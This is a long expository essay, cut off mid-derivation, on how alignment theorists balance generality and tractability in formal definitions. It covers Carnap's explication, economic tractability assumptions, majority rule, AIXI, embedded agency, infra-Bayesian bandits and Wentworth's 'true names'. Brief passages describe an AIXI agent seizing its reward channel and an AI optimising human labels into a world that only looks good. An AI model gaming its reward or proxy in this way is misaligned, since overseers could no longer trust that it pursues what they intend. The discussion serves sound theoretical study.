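# Generality and tractability in the formal definitions of alignment theory

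## What a formal definition includes and leaves out

Alignment theory is the mathematical side of research on making artificial intelligence pursue what people intend. Researchers ask whether a system is an agent, or whether it has learned human values, but the ordinary meanings of "agent" and "value" are too imprecise to prove theorems about. So theorists write and study formal definitions, which are mathematical conditions meant to stand in for the informal concepts.

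A broad formal definition of an agent covers nearly everything people would call an agent, but because it covers so much, theorists can often prove little about it. They therefore add restrictions, conditions that exclude some of the cases the informal concept covers, until the definition is tractable, meaning simple enough to prove useful things about or to compute with. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the cases it excludes, which are easy to forget once the definition is in use. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have faced this choice for longer than alignment theorists have. Some of the restrictions they chose were useful, but others misled people for decades.

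### Replacing a concept with an exact one

The standard account of the first step comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. One of his examples is replacing "warmer", which people judge by touch, with temperature, which physicists measure with a thermometer. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) lists Carnap's four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take over most of its uses, and exact, with explicit rules for applying it. It should also be fruitful, which for Carnap meant helping people formulate many general statements, either empirical laws or theorems, and it should be simple. Temperature does well on all four. What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature, thermometers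 provide explicit rules for applying the concept, and temperature appears in the gas laws, which are short equations.

Similarity and fruitfulness often conflict, and Carnap was willing to sacrifice much of the similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he allowed "considerable differences" between the old concept and the new one. His example was whales, which people counted as fish in everyday speech until biologists found it more useful to classify them differently. Exactness also narrows a concept. Carnap sympathised with Arne Naess's test, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, by which one expression is more precise than another when its admissible interpretations are a proper subset of the other's. The same article notes that Carnap never explained how to count general statements when judging fruitfulness.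 Anyone can turn one theorem into many by trivial changes, so a long list of theorems is weak evidence that a definition is good.

In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that to put scientific concepts in place of everyday ones is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Pinder reconstructs the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and neither person seems to be mistaken, which leads to the strange conclusion that the plate is neither. If "warm" is replaced with "has a high temperature", we can use a thermometer to find out who is wrong. But the puzzle then disappears because the new concept is too narrow to express it, and nobody has explained why the original reasoning looked sound.

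Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and that no one criticises a bacteriologist for using a microtome (an instrument that cuts very thin slices) instead. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that the comparison fails because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Maher offers a better defence of explication, in which the theorist proves the result for the exact concept, checks that the exact and informal concepts agree in other cases, then translates the proof back into ordinary terms to see whether it still persuades. Pinder adds that this only works if the theorist keeps using the old concept alongside the new one. This condition matters for alignment theory because a theorem about systems that maximise a utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones) bears on real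 AI systems only through a separate argument, which further proofs inside the formalism do not supply, that those systems resemble the definition in the respects the proof relies on.

### The costs of breadth

One familiar way for a definition to be too broad is to cover so much that hardly any statement is true of everything it covers. For example, almost nothing can be proved about all functions from numbers to numbers, but if we consider only continuous functions on a closed interval, we can prove that each one reaches a maximum.

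The other failure is vacuity, where everything satisfies the definition. Carnap encountered this in his work on confirmation, the relation between a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it supports. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap saw that the assumptions concerned two different relations. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H absolutely if the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed threshold. It confirms H incrementally if the probability of H given E exceeds the probability H had before. If the threshold is 50%, a positive test that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. Each of these narrower concepts rules things out, and Hempel's result no longer follows. Carnap kept both, and on his account one informal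 concept may have several exact replacements, with no single correct one. Some definitions of agency are open to a similar objection, since even a rock maximises a utility function that ranks lying still above everything else.

### Ways of narrowing, and reasons for it

The simplest way to narrow a definition is to restrict its domain, for instance to games with finitely many moves. The excluded cases are then easy to describe, even if nobody studies them. A definition can also rest on an idealisation, which is an assumption the theorist knows to be false, such as unlimited computing power. Taken literally, such a definition excludes every real case, so its results are useful only if real cases behave roughly like the ideal one.

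Theorists also narrow definitions by adding structure, which is harder to notice. A definition of an agent may include a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, or a utility function smooth enough to differentiate twice. The informal concept includes neither. A definition may also require two quantities to be exactly equal where approximate equality would do, which excludes a case in which they differ by one part in a million. Whether a theorem that relies on the definition still nearly holds in that case is a separate question. It matters for natural latents (hidden quantities that explain all the dependence between observations and that each observation reveals). Occasionally a restriction loses little generality. Mathematicians call it "without loss of generality" when they can convert every excluded case into an included one and know what is lost in the conversion.

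Economists and philosophers of economics have argued at length about why theorists impose restrictions, which is a separate question from what kind of restrictions they are. Milton Friedman defended false assumptions on the ground that only a theory's predictions matter. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, answered that Friedman had failed to distinguish negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, developed the scheme further and proposed tractability assumptions to replace the heuristic class. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, shows how the sentence "the economy is closed" can serve in any of these roles.

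| Kind of assumption | What the economist then claims | What would make the claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Foreign trade has too little effect to matter for the purpose at hand | The actual effects of trade, and the accuracy the user needs |
| Domain (Mäki's "applicability") | The model applies only where foreign trade is absent or negligible | Which economies fit that description |
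| Heuristic (Mäki's "early-step") | Later versions of the model will drop the assumption | Whether anyone drops it |
| Tractability | The problem is easier to solve with the assumption, or insoluble without it | The methods available |

The claims in the first two rows depend on the economy, while those in the last two concern the economist's working practice and can be true even when the assumption badly distorts the result. Mäki also keeps the last two rows separate. A theorist may adopt an assumption because the problem is intractable without it, later find that the omitted factor is negligible, and never have a reason to drop the assumption.

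Joan Robinson wrote in 1932 that "a set of assumptions that is manageable is likely to be unreal", and hoped that better technique would one day remove the problem. Cherrier, in *The Price of Virtue*, argues that economists instead fall into "tractability traps", in which a temporary assumption becomes a permanent convention. The representative agent, a single imaginary household that represents all households, made a generation of macroeconomic models solvable. But economists couldn't use those models to study how a shock changes the distribution of income, because the models contained only one household.

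A restriction can do worse than block a question. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, follows a case in which one produced a false finding. Robert Solow wanted in 1957 to measure productivity growth, the part of the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. The calculation needs each input's share of costs, and that requires marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, which statistical agencies do not report. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, along with constant returns to scale. Write q, n and k for the growth rates of output, labour and capital, and s for labour's share of income. Solow's measure is then

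R = (q − k) − s(n − k).

Now suppose that firms have market power and charge m times marginal cost, and let g be true productivity growth. The same measure comes to

R = g + (m − 1)s(n − k).

Under perfect competition m is 1 and R equals g. If m is larger, R overstates productivity growth whenever labour grows faster than capital, as it tends to do in a boom. Economists found that R rose in booms and fell in recessions. They also found that it disagreed with a second measure, built from prices, which should have matched it under Solow's assumptions. Robert Hall attributed the first finding at least partly to mark-ups over marginal cost, and Werner Roeger found in 1995 that mark-ups explained more than 90% of the gap between the two measures. Mark-ups, which the assumption of perfect competition excludes, had affected the data all along, but their effect looked like a change in productivity.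 Economists identified it because the two measures disagreed.

### A worked example: majority rule

Suppose three voters rank three options. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whatever the group picks, a majority prefers something else. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this cycle in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that with three or more options and no limit on how people may rank them, no method of combining rankings into a group ranking, including majority rule, meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

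In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority rule always produces a winner if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, like levels of public spending from low to high, and each voter has a favourite point and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are. If the voters are ordered by their favourites, the favourite of the middle voter, M, beats every other option. In a vote between M and any option X to its right, every voter whose favourite is M or lies to its left prefers M, because X is further from their favourite in the same direction. These voters include the middle voter, so they are more than half. The same argument applies to options to the left of M.

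The restriction also ensures that nobody gains by lying. Suppose a committee asks each voter for a favourite and adopts the median answer. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can change the outcome only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, and that moves the outcome further from the voter's true favourite.

With three options on a line, rankings are single-peaked when no voter puts the middle option last. Requiring single-peaked rankings excludes Condorcet's cycle, because every option there comes last for somebody, so no arrangement of A, B and C on a line will fit. But the restriction also excludes many cases without a cycle. Three voters with six possible rankings each can produce 216 combinations. In 48 of these every option comes last for somebody, but only 12 of the 48 contain a cycle. The other 36 have a clear majority winner. For example, the restriction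 excludes a case where two voters put A first and disagree about the rest while a third puts A last, even though A wins easily. The proportion excluded grows quickly with the number of options. Given ten options in a fixed order on a line, a voter may hold only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Some of the lost generality can be recovered. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) draws on a large literature about related conditions. Under one of them, preferences are single-peaked on a tree (a line that is allowed to branch), and a majority winner still exists. Other work in that literature studies algorithms that check whether a given set of rankings meets a condition, so a theorist can test the restriction instead of assuming it.

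The result fails when the options vary in two dimensions, say spending on schools and spending on roads. Suppose each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it, which looks like the same restriction with one more axis. If three voters' ideal points form a triangle, no policy beats all the others. The three lines along the sides of the triangle have no point in common, so any policy X lies off at least one of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the foot of the perpendicular from X to that line is closer than X to both of the ideal points on the line. Those two voters therefore prefer it to X and outvote the third. Condorcet's cycle also returns. If the ideal points are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the options are at the corners of the same triangle turned by 20 degrees about its centre, then with suitable labels the voters have exactly the rankings this example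 began with.

In the plane, a policy can win only if it is a median in every direction, which requires a rare symmetry among the voters. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that without such a point, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. A reader could not guess from the theorem about the line that it fails so completely in the plane, but could from the step in its proof that uses the restriction to a line. That step requires M to lie between a voter's favourite and X, and in a plane one policy seldom lies between two others.

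### Four views and four questions

Theorists can agree on all of this and still choose different definitions. Some start with the simplest setting that keeps the hard part of the problem, and expect to lift the restrictions later. Others want definitions that hold in the worst allowed case, because a powerful optimiser or an attacker will seek out whatever cases the definition doesn't cover. Others deny that a more general definition has to be harder to work with, since it is sometimes easier. And some would keep several limited definitions for different purposes instead of looking for a single right one.

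Formal definitions differ in whether a theorist can convert the excluded cases into included ones and know what is lost in doing so. They also differ in whether the general version still rules anything out, whether the restricted version excludes the cases that alignment needs, as it may when the concept is human values, and whether results proved under the restriction hold without it.

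## The case for starting with the simplest setting that keeps the hard part

Theorists who hold this view accept that their first definitions will not apply to any real system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion, both work this way but disagree about which difficulty the simple setting should keep.

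### Chess on an impossible computer

Yudkowsky's method, which he calls unbounded analysis, is to look for a program that would solve the problem given a computer as large as it needs, even one too large to exist. His main example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that plays perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves from the current position until it ends in a win, a loss or a draw. (The search is finite because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.) The program then works backwards from these results, giving each position the value of the best position it can move to on its own turn, or of the worst position for it that the opponent can move to on the opponent's turn.

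No computer could finish this search, and Shannon then described weaker programs that look a few moves ahead and count the pieces. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years later, in 1997. Programmers needed several new ideas first, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

To show what Shannon contributed, Yudkowsky cites an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe correctly argued that it hid a human operator. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because one chess move doesn't determine the next the way each step in arithmetic does. Poe had noticed what makes chess hard for a machine, the branching of possible moves, but mistook it for proof that a machine couldn't play. We can see from Shannon's program that the machine doesn't need to know which branch the game will take,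 because it can search them all. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who couldn't solve a problem even with infinite computing power does not yet understand what the solution has to do.

Trying to write the program also tests whether a definition has any content. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who analyses chess in terms of the "ideal goodness" of each move and represents that quantity with a Greek letter. The analysis looks formal, but a programmer who tried to implement it would not know what to write in the function that computes goodness.

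Chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules define winning exactly, so Shannon's readers could check that his program was correct without running it. Deep Blue, built later, still searched a tree of moves. Nobody has equally exact definitions of "agent" or "value", so a theorist may write an exact program for an unlimited computer and people may still dispute whether it solves the original problem.

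### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the nearest equivalent of Shannon's program for intelligence in general. It is an exact definition of an agent that acts in an unknown environment. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to maximize its total reward before some final step m.

The first part of the definition, prediction, comes from the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The agent considers every computer program that could be the environment, meaning every program that reads actions and outputs observations and rewards. It gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose outputs contradict what it has seen. The survey *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal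 if it converges to correct predictions on every computable pattern, and a weighted mixture of these programs can do this.

The second part selects the action. In the notation that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use, the agent at step k chooses the action aₖ that maximises

Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where o stands for observations and r for rewards, and the last sum covers the programs q that turn the actions a₁…aₘ into exactly those observations and rewards. The calculation resembles Shannon's tree search. The difference is that Shannon's program expects the worst reply at each of the opponent's turns, while AIXI averages over the environment's possible replies, using the weights.

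Suppose only two programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5, and the agent has one action left. The programs have weights 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the short program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the long one predicts 0 and 5, then the expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 1 for going right. AIXI therefore goes right, even though it assigns the short program four times the probability of the long one.

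No computer can run AIXI, because no general method exists for finding out which programs will ever produce an output. It was useful to alignment theorists because its definition left nothing open to interpretation. Suppose some series of actions would let the agent take over the channel that carries its reward. Programs that describe the world accurately predict very high rewards after those actions, so AIXI takes them. The formula contains nothing about what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Although the formula was exact, its reward was not a "true name" for what people want, meaning a definition that stays accurate under strong optimisation. But because it was exact, nobody could answer critics by saying they had misread the proposal, as defenders of a vaguer one would have done.

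### Two ways to simplify too much

One mistake Yudkowsky warns of is simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. His example is the tiling agents problem, in which an agent must build a successor that keeps its goals and will in turn build another. A theorist who assumes unlimited computing power might let the agent simulate its successor exactly and approve it if all goes well. But an agent must be larger than any successor it simulates exactly, so each generation would be smaller than the last. Exact simulation removes the confusing part of the problem, which is how an agent could have good reason to trust a successor whose thinking it cannot reproduce.

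Yudkowsky's remedy is to turn the complaint into a new requirement, in this case that the agent must approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will do. In the next attempt, which uses logic, the agent knows the rules of its environment, has unlimited time to search for proofs, and builds a successor only if it can prove that the result will be good. The intended argument is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions are therefore safe.

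The middle step fails because of Löb's theorem. If a system of logic can prove that P is true whenever the system can prove P, then it can already prove P. So a consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound, because it could then prove falsehoods. The agent can prove this only about successors that use a weaker logic than its own. More computing power does not help, which suggests that this version of the problem still contains something hard. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty may be an artefact of logic and may not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. If so, a critic has the well-defined task of showing how probabilities avoid it.

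The other mistake is to hide the confusing part in a residual term. AIXI's formula cannot represent an anvil falling on the agent's own computer. A theorist could add a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own hardware and thinking", but this only gives the problem a symbol unless the theorist also explains how to compute the term. Yudkowsky's warning sign for both mistakes is a paper that was very easy to write and leaves its readers no less confused about the central problem.

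That sign depends on the theorist's sense of what is confusing. A paper can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the original problem, and a theorist who has never noticed a difficulty will not notice when an assumption removes it. Yudkowsky also admits that errors are easier to overlook in a program that nobody can run.

### What a clean boundary hides

The best-known complaint that AIXI itself simplifies too much came from inside MIRI. Demski and Garrabrant do not mind that AIXI is impossible to run, since theorists study such models to understand something that also matters for programs people can run. Their objection is to the boundary between the agent and its environment. AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. An agent that is part of its world, which they call an embedded agent, differs in ways that the boundary hides:

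- It has no well-defined inputs and outputs. The world may contain copies of the agent, or someone who can predict it, and then it is unclear which events its decision controls.
- It is smaller than its world, so it cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself, so it needs some way to tell whether a change would damage its goals.
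- It consists of parts, made from the same material as everything else, and those parts can work against one another. A subsystem with the task of making money may pursue money at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve.

One of their examples shows how self-knowledge can lead a very simple agent to make the worse choice. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make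 P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

The question does not arise for AIXI, because its formula treats actions as free inputs from outside. Demski and Garrabrant accept that we can learn from AIXI about agents that come close to weighing all the possibilities correctly, but they argue that embedded agents also face several problems that are "different in kind". In their view, the boundary between agent and environment is a crucial assumption in Robert Solow's sense, meaning that the conclusions depend on it and it should therefore be realistic.

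Researchers can regain some tractability without giving up the assumption of unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct repair for these failures, in which the agent uses one mixture to predict both its own actions and its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter took the simplest environment they could, one that just echoes the agent's last action, and proved that for some sequences of actions the repaired agent never reliably learns to predict the echo. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

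Wyeth and Hutter prefer a repair that MIRI researchers built on reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can, such as what another program will do. An ordinary oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it, because a program could ask what it was about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. An agent with a reflective oracle can treat itself and other agents as ordinary programs in the environment. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat the chance to make itself more intelligent.

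### Learning in a world too complex to describe

Kosoy starts from the second item on Demski and Garrabrant's list, that an agent is smaller than its world. Kosoy set out a research programme in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The programme treats agency as a problem in learning theory, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove how well and how fast a program can learn.

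The central quantity is regret, the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent has learned. For example, if regret is about √T, it totals about 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

Most proofs of low regret assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This is rarely true for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large to work with. Realizability is even harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to learn the other's strategy, and each assumes that it belongs to some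 set. A strategy that learns well against everything in that set may itself lie outside it. If both players learn well, both of their assumptions may therefore be false.

Low regret is also impossible if the environment contains traps, which are mistakes that an agent cannot undo. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads permanently to Heaven and any other leads permanently to Hell, and in the other the outcomes are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can do no better than toss a coin, so it expects to lose half of what it could have gained. The real world is full of traps, the most obvious being death, but learning theorists exclude them, and Kosoy's programme has so far done the same.

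### Hypotheses that leave something out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, does not require realizability. Consider a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The even bits are easy to learn, but an agent whose hypotheses must describe the whole sequence may fail to learn them. Take an agent with two hypotheses that it initially considers equally likely. Under hypothesis A, even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9. Under B, each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and each even bit is 1 with probability 0.6. Suppose nine of the first ten odd bits are 1. The first twenty bits then have probability 0.1⁹ × 0.9 under A and 0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.4¹⁰ under B, which is about 4,500 times larger. The agent becomes almost certain of B and thinks the next even bit will probably be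 1, even though all ten so far were 0. It rejects A, which predicted every even bit correctly, only because each hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd bits out. It is a set of probability distributions, in this case all those under which every even bit is certain to be 0. In some of them the odd bits are coin flips, in others they are all 1, and so on. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The agent values a policy by its worst expected result. If f is the payoff and Ψ the set, that value is

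E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f],

and the agent picks the policy that makes it as large as possible.

Suppose the agent may bet £1 at even odds on each bit, or decline. A bet that an even bit will be 0 wins £1 under every distribution in the set. A bet either way on an odd bit loses £1 under at least one of them. The agent therefore bets only on the even bits, which guarantees it £1 for every two bits. The odd bits can never count against this hypothesis, because it doesn't constrain them.

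This caution costs money if the odd bits turn out to be mostly 1. But the agent can also hold more specific hypotheses. One might specify only that the even bits are 0 and that each odd bit has at least an 80% chance of being 1, whatever came before. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can secure £1.60 for every two bits. Appel and Kosoy observe that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis must earn about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. This weakens the realizability assumption, since at least one hypothesis must still be true but it can be a partial description of the world.

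Theorists who assume unlimited computing power have their own solution to the same puzzle. The usual guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the whole sequence comes from a computable source, and this sequence doesn't. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the mixture still learns any computable pattern in part of a sequence if its probabilities for 0 and 1 are rescaled to add up to 1. (They otherwise add up to less, because some programs stop producing output.) Without the rescaling, the mixture can fail even when every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and Wyeth and Hutter used this result for their echo environment. Learning can also be slow. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves that the errors on such copied bits can add up to infinity, even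 though they shrink to zero.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gets a better guarantee by comparing the predictor with an imaginary rival that predicts 0 on every even bit and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd bits. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the rival is not among the hypotheses because those forecasts are not computable. A reflective oracle makes it one of the hypotheses, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the rival's by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the program needed to describe the rival. Both have the same loss on the odd bits, so the constant limits the predictor's total loss on the even bits, however long the sequence. This solves the puzzle without worst-case reasoning, but it requires an oracle that a real computer could only approximate, without knowing how close the approximation was.

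### The bounds so far

Kosoy's own approach has to work with limited computing power, and the results so far concern simple problems. Most are about bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and the situation resets each round. In the robust version, each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every arm, and an adversary picks one from the set each round. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the most that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could have guaranteed.

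This is a lower standard than comparison with the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some problems with many steps, any agent's regret under the hindsight standard must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a bound of about √T for problems in which linear equations link the arms to the possible outcomes. Kosoy wanted to test whether infra-Bayesian agents could learn from a reasonable amount of data. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy explained the restriction to linear models by calling them a "conveniently simple setting where we actually know how to prove things", and left open whether they would have any part in the final theory.

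Appel and Kosoy generalised this in 2025. They defined a number that measures how much an agent might lose by confusing hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. They showed that a problem is learnable, with regret below T raised to some power less than 1, only if this number shrinks fast enough as the agent's knowledge improves. This condition is sufficient if the agent can also estimate the hypotheses well enough.

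The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds were badly wrong for long, the bettor for a true hypothesis would end up with more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the total error must be small.

Their method also covers problems with several steps. For T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A actions, regret is at most about √(H²S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). But their upper and lower bounds don't match, and their algorithm may take impractically long to run.

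*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) is about running time. Kosoy and Pathak first had to define an efficient learner. The obvious definition requires only that regret grow more slowly than T and that running time be polynomial. This excludes almost nothing, because a very slow learner can qualify by delaying its calculations until enough rounds have passed for their running time to count as polynomial. Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret to stay below T raised to a fixed power less than 1.

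They then found an efficient learner for linear problems in which both the arms and the outcomes form a ball. It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible, plays the most promising arm until the results stray too far from the estimate, then widens the estimate and chooses again. This happens only about log T times. If λ is the regret allowed before each change, total regret is about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes this about √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better. They had proved a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

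Small changes to the setting, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The probability distributions over three or more outcomes form a simplex, so the tractable case excludes a very ordinary one. Kosoy had earlier guessed that an efficient algorithm for the linear problem existed and nobody had found it yet, which turned out to be true for balls but not for simplexes. In most of the hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. But Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy for such an agent and learning is still hard, so a fast way to choose the best arm would not be enough.

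Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment the agent chose between two arms, and in "risky" worlds the arm that usually gave the higher reward sometimes lost it 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure. The experiment shows that the decision rule works as designed, and that its caution increases regret when most worlds are safe. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the agent's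 regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The arm with the large losses also wasn't a trap in the strict sense, because the agent could always keep playing.

### What each programme leaves out

Yudkowsky is willing to assume unlimited computing power and an environment with known rules, because he is confused about how an agent can reason about itself and its successors. Agents in the tiling problem have nothing to learn. Kosoy will not assume that the agent is more powerful than its world, because Kosoy sees the difficulty as learning about a world too complex to describe. The infra-Bayesian results instead assume that every round or episode starts afresh and that no mistake is permanent, and they keep the clean boundary between the agent and its environment.

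Each programme therefore leaves out the problem central to the other. An agent that builds a bad successor may never act again, so self-modification is a trap in Kosoy's terms, and none of the regret bounds apply to it. The tiling problem includes the decision to build a successor, but its agent already knows the rules of its world, so it never has to learn from experience which successors are bad.

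## The case for definitions that hold under optimisation and attack

The alignment researcher John Wentworth sets a stricter standard than Yudkowsky or Kosoy for any definition people intend to rely on with a powerful AI. Such an AI will compare far more options than its designers can check, and will tend to choose the ones the definition gets wrong.

### Nails and radio signals

Wentworth's argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails that were more like lumps of steel. Number and weight are proxies, which people measure because they can't directly measure what they want. Both had probably tracked usefulness well enough while nobody was trying to maximise them. Goodhart's law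 is the name for this pattern, in which a proxy stops being a good one once people or machines optimise for it.

Wentworth expects the same from an AI that learns from human labels of "good" and "bad". Things that look good in everyday life usually are good, but an AI that searches hard for whatever looks best to its labellers may find a world that looks wonderful and is not actually good. Even with perfect labels, the AI might learn a goal that matches them only in situations like those it trained on. Wentworth compares this to humans, who use condoms even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

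Wentworth disputes the common conclusion that every proxy must eventually fail, using the example of a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its engineers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but an attacker still extracts information using fourth-order statistics. If the engineers had instead ensured zero mutual information, no attacker could have learned anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

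For example, suppose the internal signal X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the leaked signal Y has the same size as X but a random sign. Whatever X is, Y is zero on average, so the correlation is zero. But an attacker who ignores the sign of Y learns the size of X every time. The leak shows up in the average of X²Y², a product of four factors, which is 8.5 but would be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 if the signals were independent.

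Mutual information compares the probability of each pair of values with the probability it would have if the signals were independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Eight pairs are possible here, each with probability 1/8, compared with 1/16 if X and Y were independent. Every logarithm is therefore log₂ 2 = 1, and Y leaks 1 bit out of the 2 that specify X. Mutual information is zero only when p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y) for every pair. Y then has the same distribution whatever X is, so zero mutual information rules out every method of learning about X from Y alone, not just the one that a correlation test rules out.

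Wentworth uses zero mutual information as his main example of a true name, a definition that survives strong optimisation. He wants true names for goals, optimisation, world models and abstraction. He accepts that people sometimes succeed without them. Competitive markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had a theory of either, and one-time pads (keys as long as the message, used once) were obviously secure before anyone proved it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and Wentworth expects a failed alignment technique to look fine at first.

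A true name should turn up in many instances of the concept. The main test is whether proofs and experiments show that systems satisfying it also have the other properties people expect. In Wentworth's example, we could define force by how far a spring stretches, but we trust the definition mainly because force so reliably equals mass times acceleration.

### Why small errors matter less than rare ones

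One commenter objected that no real device has exactly zero mutual information, and that no finite sample could confirm zero even if a device had it. For example, two independent coins tossed three times each may both land heads, heads, tails, and so look connected. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation.

To see why, let u be true utility and v the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest true utility and b the option with the highest proxy. Then

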